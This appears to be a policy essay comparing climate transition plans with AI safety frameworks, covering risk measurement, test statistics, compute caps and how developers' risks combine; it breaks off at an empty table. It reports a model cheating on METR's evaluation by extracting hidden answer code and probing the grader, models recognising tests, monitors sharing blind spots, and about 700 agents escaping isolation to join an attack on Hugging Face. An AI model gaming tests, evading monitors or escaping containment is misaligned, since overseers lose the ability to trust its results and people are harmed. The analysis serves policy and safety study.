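Calculating Scope 1 emissions, which are the company's own, is mostly arithmetic. Each tonne of pure limestone that a cement kiln fully breaks down gives off 0.44 tonnes of carbon dioxide, because chemistry fixes the proportion, and each unit of fuel also gives off a known amount. The company can calculate both from the plant's purchase records. Scope 2 emissions, which come from purchased energy, also depend on the grid's emission rate. If the plant buys 200 million kilowatt-hours from a grid that emits 0.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, its Scope 2 emissions from that electricity are 60,000 tonnes.

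Companies often have to guess their scope 3 emissions, which run from the supplier's trucks to the customer's use of the product. A common method is to multiply spending by the industry's average emissions per euro. Suppose the cement maker spends €100 million on machinery. One database gives 0.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide per euro, which makes 30,000 tonnes, and another gives 0.5 kilograms, which makes 50,000. If the machines' price rises by 10%, so does the estimate, even though the company has bought the same machines. Companies also leave some emissions out. *Harmonizing corporate carbon footprints* (Klaaßen and Stoll, 2021) found that the technology companies it studied omitted about half of their total emissions from their reports.

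Methane causes a different problem, because it leaks from wells, pipes and valves without anyone buying or selling it. *Assessment of methane emissions from the U.S. oil and gas supply chain* (Alvarez, Zavala-Araiza, Lyon and colleagues, 2018) used measurements at facilities, checked against aircraft data, to estimate that leakage in 2015 was about 60% above the official inventory. Companies also have to convert methane emissions into carbon dioxide equivalent. A tonne of methane from fossil fuels causes about 30 times as much warming as a tonne of carbon dioxide over 100 years, but about 80 times as much over 20 years. A company that leaks 10,000 tonnes of methane could therefore report about 300,000 or 800,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, though reporting standards generally prescribe the 100-year figure.

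A scope 3 target is set for an estimate of emissions, but the errors are usually tens of per cent, or a factor of two or three. Emissions also have a true value, and somebody who doubts a gas company's report can check it by flying an aircraft with a methane sensor over the gas field.

### How many tests would show that a model is safe

For AI, the quantity that matters is the chance that a developer's models will cause a catastrophe in a given year. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, a blog post from about 2023, draws many parallels between the two problems. But it lists measurement among the differences that make AI harder, because warming can be measured objectively, while AI capabilities, and especially AI risks, cannot.

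The obvious way to measure a chance of failure is to run tests. Suppose testers run a model n times, the runs are independent, and the model never fails. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound on p with 95% confidence is the failure rate at which that chance is 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

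A hundred clean runs therefore show only that the model fails less than about 3% of the time. To show that it fails less than once in a million runs, testers need three million clean runs. At $10 each, those runs would cost $30 million, and a run in which the model works for several days on a realistic task may cost much more than $10.

Even a failure rate of one in a million may be far too high for a product that many people use. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) puts OpenAI's traffic at about 2.5 billion prompts a day, so that rate would mean 2,500 failures a day. If a single failure could be catastrophic, and the developer wanted no more than a 1% chance of one in a year, the rule of three would require 300 times the year's traffic without a failure. The real requirement is lower because most prompts can't lead to a catastrophe whatever the model answers, but nobody knows what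 share of prompts could.

Engineers in other industries claim failure rates too low to show by testing the whole system. Aircraft designers, for instance, aim for no more than about one failure in a billion flight hours for faults that would destroy the aircraft. Showing this with test flights would take about three billion hours, so they test the parts and multiply the probabilities of failure. If an aircraft has three hydraulic systems, each of which fails on average once in 1,000 hours, and the failures are independent, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours.

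An AI developer could try something similar. Suppose the model attempts something dangerous in 1 of 100 tasks, a second model monitoring it misses 1 in 100 of these attempts, and a human reviewer misses 1 in 100 of those the monitor missed. Then one dangerous action gets through per million tasks. But the monitor may well come from the same developer and have learned from similar data. If it has the same blind spots as a result and misses half of the attempts, 50 dangerous actions get through per million tasks.

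Runs aren't independent in ordinary testing either. Every run of a model uses the same weights, so a flaw that a particular situation triggers may appear every time that situation arises and never otherwise. If testers run 300 scenarios 10,000 times each, they have three million runs, but for predicting how the model behaves in a situation they didn't think of, they have something closer to 300 trials, and the rule of three gives a bound of 1%.

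The rule also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use. Test designers can include only situations they have imagined, and a criminal who wants a model's help with a weapon will keep trying prompts until one works, rather than pick them at random. Models can also recognise tests. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, its results are little evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, and running the test another million times will not change that.

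### Three measurements of one model

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, ran into several of these problems in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It was trying to measure the model's time horizon on software tasks, which is easier to measure than the chance of a catastrophe. The time horizon here is the length of the tasks that the model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human.

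The model cheated. METR uses the word for exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out how the test would judge it. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up, so the result depended on what it did with those attempts:

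| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. The middle interval runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work. METR did not regard any of the figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but based this on the general trend and on other test results that OpenAI had shared.

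A better test suite might narrow the range, and one model's results don't prove that measurement is impossible. But even a perfect suite would leave another problem that METR observed. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse behaviour. METR wrote that it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A developer that reports fewer cases of deception may therefore have models that are more honest or models that are better at deceiving, whereas a company that reports fewer tonnes of carbon dioxide has either cut its emissions or made an error that an auditor can look for.

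The time horizon is also an uneven unit, unlike a tonne of carbon dioxide. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that tasks that take a person 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30, whereas beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

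Test tasks may also differ from real work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and so overstate what AI can do in a real company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) partly supports him. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. A single figure for task length hides large differences between types of work, since the agents' rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also say in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

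A good measurement is little use for a public target if outsiders can't check it. Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust, whereas they would not have to do so with a cement maker's limestone purchases.

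### Whether climate policy knows its own worst case

One defence of the analogy is that climate policymakers don't know the chance of a catastrophe either. The economist Martin Weitzman made the best-known version of this argument in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). Scientists are unsure how much the world would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. The usual estimate is about 3 °C, but Weitzman read 22 studies as together implying roughly a 5% chance of more than 7 °C and a 1% chance of more than 10 °C.

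Weitzman thought that this distribution had a fat tail, meaning that the chance of extreme outcomes falls slowly as they get worse. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance of damage worth $10 trillion, a 1 in 100 chance of $100 trillion, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of $1,000 trillion. Each possibility adds $1 trillion to the expected loss. If the series continues, the expected loss has no limit, and nearly all of it comes from outcomes that nobody has observed. With a thin tail, the chances fall so fast that the worst outcomes add almost nothing.

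Weitzman's model measures loss in human welfare, which falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. He called the result a dismal theorem because it makes ordinary cost-benefit analysis depend on the shape of the probability distribution's tail, and we can learn very little about that shape from limited data. We can likewise learn very little about the tail of AI risk from a test programme with 300 scenarios.

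William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that Weitzman had made an important point about how analysts choose probability distributions, but that his theorem holds only under limited conditions. Robert Pindyck, in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011), objected to the assumption that the value of an extra dollar grows without limit as people get poorer. If that value has an upper limit, the expected loss is finite even with a fat tail, and a thin-tailed distribution can justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. Since Weitzman wrote, climate scientists have also narrowed their estimates of the warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. In its 2021 assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged it very likely that this warming would be between 2 and 5 °C.

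These economists disagree about how much the world should spend to avoid emissions. Legislators can tell companies to emit less without settling that disagreement, because each extra tonne of carbon dioxide makes the worst outcomes more likely whether the tail is fat or thin. Weitzman does show that policymakers don't know how likely the worst case is for climate change, as with AI. But this doesn't help a legislator set a target for AI, because climate targets depend on having something to count that reliably makes catastrophe more likely, not on knowing the chance of catastrophe.

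### Counting near misses

One candidate for such a count is the number of incidents that could have become much worse. In a prominent example from July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of about 1,200 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), which it believed it had isolated from one another. According to METR's August 2026 investigation, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test would score them.

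This incident provided information that no laboratory test had. It showed that the agents could get round their isolation and that hundreds of them could fail together, so their failures were far from independent. The incident may also have changed the company's behaviour. OpenAI reports that its documented work on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September 2026, and that it grew faster after the company responded to the breach.

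Nuclear regulators have gone further by assigning probabilities to near misses. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates the chance that each significant event at a power plant, such as the loss of a backup generator, would have led to reactor core damage. It counts the event as a precursor if that chance was at least one in a million. The method works because engineers have a detailed model of the plant, with failure rates for the pumps, valves and generators that could still have prevented an accident.

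Nobody has such a model for AI. Suppose developers report ten serious incidents in a year. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, the expected number of catastrophes would be 0.01. If each had a 1 in 20 chance, it would be 0.5. The incident reports would be the same in both cases. Even the number of incidents in July 2026 is unclear, because you could count a single breach, 700 attackers, or every message in which an agent agreed to take part.

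Counting the wrong incidents can also mislead. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. An independent panel later found that BP had taken its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its refining processes were safe. But a drop in injuries such as trips is weak evidence about whether a refinery tower will overflow. Similarly, a drop in chatbot complaints would be weak evidence about the risk of a biological attack.

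Reporting laws should help, but how much depends on how they define an incident. SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident. Two of them, loss of control and interference with model weights, count only if they lead to death or bodily injury. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has already come about. If the Hugging Face breach injured nobody, the law would cover it only as the fourth kind, a model's deception of its developer, and lawyers could dispute whether it qualified. A law that aims to collect near misses should not require injury, because an incident that injures someone is no longer a near miss.

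An incident count would be a harmful target, because a developer that promised to halve its incidents could keep the promise by monitoring its models less. A rise in reported incidents would also be hard to interpret, as were the higher reported releases of toxic chemicals associated with filing fees. Models might have become more dangerous, or companies might have started looking for incidents. Legislators should seek incident reports and the investigations that follow, but avoid rewarding low counts.

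### Metering computing power

Computing power, or compute, is a more promising substitute for the tonne. It is physical, expensive and easy to count, and frontier models need a lot of it. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph points out that data centres already meter, log and bill for it. He proposes a system modelled on the EU's carbon market, in which emissions have fallen by about 47% since 2005. A regulator would cap the total compute available for high-stakes training runs, and developers would need tradable permits for their share.

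Christoph's proposal would also weight permits by risk. Independent evaluators would give each developer a multiplier based on its safeguards. For a run of 10^26 operations, a careful developer with a multiplier of 0.8 would need permits for 8 × 10^25 operations, and a careless one with a multiplier of 2 would need permits for 2 × 10^26. Safety work would then save the developer money, much as a more efficient kiln saves money under a carbon price.

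There is a reasonable case for treating compute as a sign of danger. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that governments can know how much compute a model will use before it is trained, but often learn what it can do only after the developer has trained or even released it. Models trained with more compute have also generally been more capable. OpenAI used about 10,000 times as much compute to train GPT-4 as it did to train GPT-2. Few companies can afford training runs this large, and few factories make the chips.

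But efficiency has opposite effects in the two cases. A cement maker that produces more cement per tonne of carbon dioxide can make the same amount with less harm, while an AI developer that gets more ability out of each operation can build a more dangerous model within the same limit. If training efficiency doubled every year, then after three years a cap of 10^26 operations would allow a model that would have taken 8 × 10^26 operations when the cap was new. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly.

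A cap would also give developers a reason to look for these improvements. Bornstein and Bedi describe how the Chinese developer DeepSeek, with limited access to the best chips because of US export controls, matched frontier models at a fraction of the cost. They want a cap-and-trade system for AI partly to encourage more of this, because they aim to save energy and help smaller companies compete. For somebody worried about catastrophe, the same success would mean that the cap did not fully limit how capable models could become.

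Training is also only part of a model's compute. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that OpenAI uses around 10^27 operations a year to answer users' prompts, about as many as it takes to train a state-of-the-art model. A limit on training wouldn't restrict this use, and a developer could let a moderately sized model work on a problem for longer. Christoph himself mentions the danger that developers might split one large training run into several small ones to stay below the threshold.

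Christoph concedes that "compute is not harm". His proposal would multiply a developer's metered compute by a number that evaluators choose. To set the multipliers at 0.8 and 2, the evaluators would have to judge that the careless developer was two and a half times as risky as the other. If they could do that reliably, legislators would hardly need the meter. Compute works much better for deciding roughly who has to write a plan, which is how California and the EU use it, than for measuring whether the plan is succeeding. A developer that doubled its compute and spent half of it on testing could easily be safer than before.

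### Existing estimates of AI risk

Several groups have nevertheless tried to estimate the risk itself, most simply by asking people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers. Asked for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, the median respondent answered 5%. Other respondents were asked for the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%. The outcome can't be more likely to result from one cause than from all causes combined, so the wording of the question affected the answers at least as much as the respondents' knowledge did.

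Debate does not seem to resolve disagreement between experts quickly. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes a tournament in which specialists and forecasters with strong track records exchanged arguments for months. At the end, the AI specialists' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the forecasters' was 0.38%. If a law required a developer to keep its estimated risk below 1%, the developer could comply by choosing experts who give low estimates.

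A second approach is to break the disaster into steps, so that a reader who disagrees with the estimate can see which step to dispute. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith gave probabilities to six claims, each on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. The first is that people will be able to build sufficiently advanced and agentic AI by 2070 (65%), and the last is that humanity's loss of power would be a catastrophe (95%). Multiplying the six probabilities (65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%) gives about 5%. If both of the 40% figures were 60%, the result would be about 12%. Carlsmith was open about this sensitivity, and he later raised his own estimate to more than 10%.

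Narrower estimates can draw on better data. For cyberattacks, an analyst might start from the number of criminal groups, the number of attacks each makes in a year, the share that succeed and the average damage. If 100 groups each make 20 attacks, 5% succeed, and each success costs $1 million, the annual damage is $100 million. If a new model raises the success rate to 8%, the annual damage rises by $60 million. Analysts can check the first calculation against insurance and police records, and experiments with and without the model can inform the second. But this method works best for frequent, moderate harms. For a single attack that causes more than $1 billion in damage, or an engineered pathogen, most of the inputs are again expert opinion.

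### What is left of the target clause

A legislator could copy the form of Article 22's target clause and require each developer to keep the yearly chance of a catastrophe below, say, 1 in 10,000. The number would be useful as a statement of how much risk society is prepared to accept, which SB 53 lacks. But it would not work as a target for the company, because no feasible test programme could show that a developer had met it, and two honest analysts' estimates of the chance could differ by a factor of ten. Planning rules are meant to avoid the problem of enforcing a target that nobody can measure, and including this one would bring that problem back.

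Developers should still publish their estimates. The EU code already allows for probability distributions, and a law could require developers to give a range, their method, the names or at least the expertise of the people who made the estimate, and the assumption that affects it most. A regulator can learn something if one developer's estimate is 50 times another's. The law should penalise developers for failing to explain an estimate or for concealing evidence against it, because penalising high estimates would lead developers to report low ones.

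The binding targets would have to refer to things that developers control and inspectors can count. For example, a developer could commit itself to these before any of its models passes a stated capability threshold:

- staff review 95% of the alerts from internal monitoring within an hour;
- outside testers have six weeks with the model, including a version without its safeguards;
- an independent team tries to steal the weights at least twice a year, and the developer repairs every weakness it finds within 30 days.

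A developer could meet all three and still cause a catastrophe, so somebody competent has to judge whether they are the right three. They will also go out of date, whereas the cement maker's target for 2050, set in tonnes, will mean the same thing in 2050 as it does now. If an AI developer had promised in 2024 to take extra precautions once a model's time horizon reached 100 hours on METR's tasks, nobody could have said in June 2026 whether GPT-5.6 Sol had reached that threshold. A target clause for AI therefore needs rules for replacing a measure once models become too capable for it, and for what the developer must do in the meantime. The cautious rule is to treat the threshold as passed if any reasonable way of scoring the test puts the model above it.

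## Harm that adds up and harm from a single failure

Even if we could measure each AI developer's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, a critic could still object that cutting risk differs from cutting emissions. A tonne of carbon dioxide does nearly the same damage whoever emits it, so one company's cut can substitute for another's. But a single careless AI developer could cause a catastrophe however careful the others were.

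Whether something adds up is a separate question from whether it can be measured. Methane leaks add up, although companies measure them badly. Each stretch of a sea dyke is easy to measure, but you can't tell from the sum of the heights whether the town will flood, because the water comes in at the lowest stretch.

### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

A public good benefits everybody, whether or not they helped to provide it. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of what people contributed. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) added cases in which the amount depends only on the smallest contribution (the weakest link) or only on the largest (the best shot). Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the three rules with a walled city, whose safety may depend on the total work the builders put into the wall, on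 the height of the wall at its lowest point, or, if there are several walls, on the height of the highest one.

Scott Barrett sorted international problems in a similar way in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). In his table, which AI Impacts (2016) reproduces, climate change depends on total effort, disease eradication on the weakest link, and asteroid defence on the single best effort. Countries need a different agreement for each. To cut emissions, they have to agree on what each will do, whereas for a weakest-link problem they have to set a minimum standard for everyone.

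*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies all three rules to AI safety. Developing common safety standards takes a total effort by many parties, unsafe development in any one place could endanger everybody, and a breakthrough in safety research would be a best shot that others could copy. Working out how the companies' risks combine helps show which rule matters for a law about company plans.

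### Five developers with a 1% risk each

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a race in which each developer has an independent chance of causing a disaster. The chance that no developer causes one is the product of each developer's chance of not causing one. If developer i has a risk of pᵢ, the total risk of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

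If five developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. If four of them cut their risk to 0.1%, the total falls to 1 − 0.99 × 0.999⁴, or 1.4%. Adding the individual risks gives almost the same totals, 5% and 1.4%, because with risks this small, two developers will hardly ever cause a catastrophe in the same year. The four developers have removed most of the danger even though the fifth did nothing.

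If one developer has a risk of 20% and the other four have 1% each, the total risk is 23.2%, and making those four perfectly safe only lowers it to 20%. Simply adding the risks gives almost the same result, a fall from 24% to 20%, even though the case resembles a weakest-link problem. Similarly, if one cement maker emitted 20 million tonnes a year and four others emitted 1 million each, eliminating the emissions of those four would still leave 20 million of the original 24 million tonnes. The developer example shows that one company can be responsible for most of a risk, not that risks don't add up.

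Adding risks together overstates the total when the risks are large. If five developers each run a 1% risk a year for ten years, the total risk is 39%, but addition gives 50%. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, avoids this by adding hazards, which are the rates at which catastrophes occur if none has happened yet. A hazard of 1% a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which corresponds to a probability of about 11%.

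In Gan's main scenario, three racing labs have a combined 75% chance of catastrophe during a period of rapid progress. If one lab almost stopped its research on more capable models and the others carried on, nearly a third of the hazard would disappear, but the probability would fall only to about 61%. In the model, the other two labs also slow down somewhat, which lowers it to 57%. A common rule that held all three to the same slow pace would lower it to 6%. Gan took the 75% from another group's worked example and does not offer it as an estimate. But the model shows why one company's restraint is worth less when its competitors are very dangerous, since the catastrophe it avoids causing may happen anyway.

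### When failures are not independent

The five developers may train their models in similar ways, and the models may share a flaw. Suppose that any situation that defeats a safer developer's precautions also defeats those of every riskier developer. The total risk is then the highest of the five individual risks, so the weakest-link rule holds exactly. The total starts at 1% instead of 4.9%, but it stays at 1% when four of the developers cut their own risk to 0.1%.

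Jensen and colleagues also consider a case in which only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. The total risk is then an average of the developers' risks, weighted by each one's chance of winning. The table assumes all five are equally likely to win.

| How the risks combine | All five at 1% | Four cut to 0.1% | One at 20%, four at 1% | The four become perfectly safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
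| Simple addition, as with tonnes | 5% | 1.4% | 24% | 20% |
| Independent failures | 4.9% | 1.4% | 23.2% | 20% |
| One shared cause | 1% | 1% | 20% | 20% |
| Only the winner can cause a catastrophe | 1% | 0.28% | 4.8% | 4% |

The last row understates the risk if cutting corners helps a developer to win. If the developer with the 20% risk has a 50% chance of winning, the overall risk rises from 4.8% to 10.5%.

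Companies can also learn from each other's failures. *Safety Cases* (2024) rejects the formula that treats failures as independent when a single developer runs many AI systems, because a developer who catches one system trying to escape will watch the rest more closely. The same should apply between companies if they hear about each other's near misses. This is another reason for a law to require incident reports, and to require them to be shared with competitors where this is safe.

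Misuse is different again, because criminals can choose their supplier. Suppose 100 fraudsters use AI models, 20 from each of five developers, and each does $1 million of damage. If four developers block their fraudsters and those fraudsters give up, the damage falls from $100 million to $20 million. If they all switch to the fifth developer, it stays at $100 million. Google DeepMind accepts that its framework will protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection" (quoted in Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*). Climate policy has a milder version of this problem. If a carbon price closes a cement kiln and builders import cement instead, some of the emissions only move abroad.

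*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found clauses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks that let them judge their safeguards against their competitors' practices. Anthropic reasoned that if another company had already released a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, the extra risk from its own model would be small. That is reasonable for fraud, because fraudsters can switch to the other company's model, but not for independent accidents. If one developer has a 20% risk of causing a catastrophe and a second lets its own risk rise from 1% to 2%, the total risk rises from 20.8% to 21.6%.

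### What remains of the contrast

Some AI harms accumulate much as emissions do, so it is too simple to say that emissions add up and AI risk does not. Anterola and colleagues calculate the harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks by adding up the expected damage from each type of attack. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, within a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. If the models of five developers each add $2 billion to this annual cost and criminals do not switch to another model, each developer that halves its share reduces the cost by $1 billion. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists accumulative risk among the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, so gradual harm may not stay small.

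Emissions are fairly concentrated. In 2014, Richard Heede traced 63% of industrial carbon dioxide and methane emissions since 1751 to just 90 producers of fossil fuels and cement. But the largest single company was responsible for less than 4%, so a climate law that missed that company could still cover almost all emissions.

A more important difference is that the risk an AI developer creates may not be proportional to its size. A cement maker that doubles its output without changing its kilns roughly doubles its emissions. An AI developer that doubles its sales may add little risk, while a small one can add a great deal by publishing its model weights, because anyone can then copy the model and remove its safeguards. Anterola and colleagues represent the effect of access with a multiplier, which is 1 for a model that the public can use through the developer's servers, lower if the developer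 restricts access, and can be higher if the weights are public.

Catastrophic harm from AI is also all or nothing. If the cement maker misses its target by 0.3 million tonnes, it does 0.3 million tonnes' worth of damage and can try to make up for it the following year. A developer with bad safeguards will usually do no catastrophic damage in a given year, until one year it does. Both can have the same expected harm, but only the cement maker's shortfall shows up in each yearly report, while there is still time to correct it.

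### Who has to plan, and how well

If a climate law produces four excellent plans and one empty one, the four still cut emissions. The same may be true of AI plans if the developers' risks are small, similar and independent, but a legislator can't know that they are. If one developer accounts for most of the risk, or if failures share a cause, the worst plan matters more than the average one. An AI law therefore needs a minimum standard for every plan more than Article 22 did, but SB 53 mostly lacks one.

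Companies are unlikely to reach such a standard by themselves, because safety work reduces the developer's sales and mostly benefits others. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, also makes this point. In the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the size of the catastrophe has no effect on the race, because it enters every competitor's calculation in the same way and cancels out. The labs in Gan's model take some account of the danger, but each counts only its own share of the hazard it adds.

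Hirshleifer's theory gives a little more reason for hope. He found that people neglect a public good less when it depends on the weakest link, since nobody can leave the work to others. If your stretch of a dyke is the lowest, you won't stay dry because your neighbour raises theirs. But Varian adds that the result then depends on whoever has the least to gain from effort relative to its cost. Among AI developers, this might be a company that considers catastrophe very unlikely, or one that would lose its investors if it delayed a release. Where costs differ, he also finds that more contributors make a weakest-link system less reliable.

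Varian's remedy is a standard of due care. A party that meets the standard owes nothing if the system fails, and one that falls short pays for the failure, so each has a reason to meet the standard if the others do. Varian also considers making one party compensate the other whenever the system fails, but the compensated party would then have no reason to be careful, so this doesn't work when both need to be. He was writing about computer systems. With frontier AI, no developer could pay for a large enough catastrophe, so regulators would have to enforce the standard beforehand, for example by fining a developer that skips a required test.

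Anterola and colleagues propose something similar for AI, with common minimum thresholds that are measured in a shared way and that any company could exceed. They think a workable numerical threshold for cyberattacks is achievable, though their own figures are illustrative. For biological attacks, they think the evidence is still too thin. A legislator could start with procedures instead, such as a minimum period of outside testing.

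### Size thresholds

Article 22 required plans from companies based on their turnover and staff numbers, which are poor measures of emissions. A software company with €500 million in turnover and enough staff would have needed a plan, while a cement maker with €440 million would not. Omitting the cement maker would have been tolerable, because one that emits 2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year accounts for only about one part in 20,000 of the world's emissions.

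A similar mistake could undermine an AI law. Suppose a revenue threshold covers the four developers at 1% but misses the one at 20%. Even if compliance made all four perfectly safe, the total risk would fall only from 23.2% to 20%. If the law instead covered only the dangerous developer and made it perfectly safe, the total would fall to 3.9%. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that thresholds based on a developer's size may miss important companies, and cites China's DeepSeek as a small organisation with an influential model. The report considers training compute a more attractive basis for a threshold.

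A size threshold is still useful because it spares companies that can't afford the paperwork. As Belfield notes, a compute threshold partly does this too, because an organisation that can pay for a very large training run can probably also pay to comply. A sensible law might apply a short list of minimum duties to every developer whose model passes a compute or capability threshold, whatever its revenue, and reserve the longer reports for large companies. It could also let the regulator add a smaller developer by name if tests showed that its model was dangerous.

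### Dividing a budget and buying offsets

Governments can divide a carbon budget however they like, as long as the shares add up to the total. If companies received shares of the 150 Gt that remain for 1.5 °C in proportion to their present emissions, the hypothetical cement maker would get about 6.9 million tonnes, enough for three and a half years at its current rate and about half of what it plans to emit between 2030 and 2050. If the shares followed sales, it would probably get much less, and a software company might get more than it could use. The warming would be the same either way, though people can argue about which split is fairer. The main technical problem is double counting, because emissions from the coal that the kiln burns count in both the cement maker's scope 1 and the mining company's scope 3.

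In theory, a legislator could divide a risk budget too, but the right division would depend on the size of each developer's risk and on how the risks overlap, which nobody knows. Suppose society accepted a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe. If failures were independent, each of five developers could have 0.2%, for a total of about 1%. If all the failures had one shared cause, each developer could have 1% and the total would still be 1%.

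Offsets have the same difficulty. If the cement maker emits an extra 100,000 tonnes and pays somebody else to remove as much from the air, the climate is no worse off, provided the removal is real and permanent. Two AI developers with independent risks could in theory make a similar trade, since 2% and 1% give the same total whichever company has the 2%. But somebody would have to verify the percentage point of risk reduction that one sold to the other. There would also be very little to buy, because the developer at 20% could pay for perfect safety at all four competitors and still leave the world with a 20% risk. If its model then caused a catastrophe, safety work at other companies could not reverse it.

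An AI plan law should therefore not let a developer count safety work at other companies towards its own minimum duties. It can still encourage developers to share research, because a published fix for a common flaw could make all five safer. A developer's plan could list shared research separately, after the safeguards on its own models.

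## Ending a harmful activity or carrying on safely

The end point of a climate transition plan is net zero. A company reaches it when it has cut its emissions as far as it can and takes as much carbon dioxide out of the air as it still puts in. An AI safety framework has no such end point. The developer expects to build a more capable model next year and another the year after, and the framework explains how it will keep the danger in check. A critic could argue:

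1. A climate plan works because it leads to a state in which the company no longer does the harm.
2. An AI developer intends to carry on with the activity that creates the danger, so its plan cannot lead to such a state.
3. A plan law copied from climate policy would therefore make AI developers manage a danger for ever, and nobody could say that a plan had succeeded.

### What happens at net zero

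Global warming roughly stops once the world's net emissions reach zero. But a cement maker that reaches net zero in 2050 has to maintain it every year after that, much as an AI developer has to maintain its safeguards. If the cement maker's carbon capture equipment breaks down, its kiln starts adding to warming again. The first premise is therefore a little too strong.

A company that reaches net zero stops adding to its total net emissions, whereas an AI developer that holds its yearly risk of catastrophe steady keeps adding to its total risk. At 0.1% a year, the total is about 3% over 30 years and almost 10% over a century. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as accepting that we can never reduce risks to precisely zero, although the right choices can make them very small. Even a very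 small yearly risk adds up if it never falls, but if a developer started at 1% and halved its risk every year, the total over all future years would be just under 2%. A risk that keeps falling is the nearest thing to net zero that a developer could aim for, though nobody could confirm that it was falling on schedule.

### A coal mine, a steelmaker and an AI developer

Suppose a mine sells 5 million tonnes of coal a year to power stations. Burning a tonne of hard coal releases about 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the mine's customers emit about 12 million tonnes. The mine could replace its diesel trucks with electric ones and save perhaps 50,000 tonnes, but its customers would still emit 12 million. Unless the power stations capture their carbon, the mine has to close or change its business.

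A steelmaker can instead cut its emissions by changing how it makes iron. Iron ore is mostly iron combined with oxygen. In a blast furnace, carbon from coal removes the oxygen and forms carbon dioxide. This reaction alone produces about 1.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of iron, and a typical plant emits about 2 tonnes per tonne of steel, including emissions from fuel and other processes. Hydrogen can also remove the oxygen, producing water instead of carbon dioxide. If the hydrogen and electricity come from clean sources, a plant that makes 3 million tonnes of steel a year can keep making that amount with very few emissions.

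An AI developer intends to keep building models while lowering the chance that they cause a catastrophe, much as a steelmaker keeps making steel while cutting its emissions.

| Firm | What it sells | Harmful by-product | What a successful plan ends |
|---|---|---|---|
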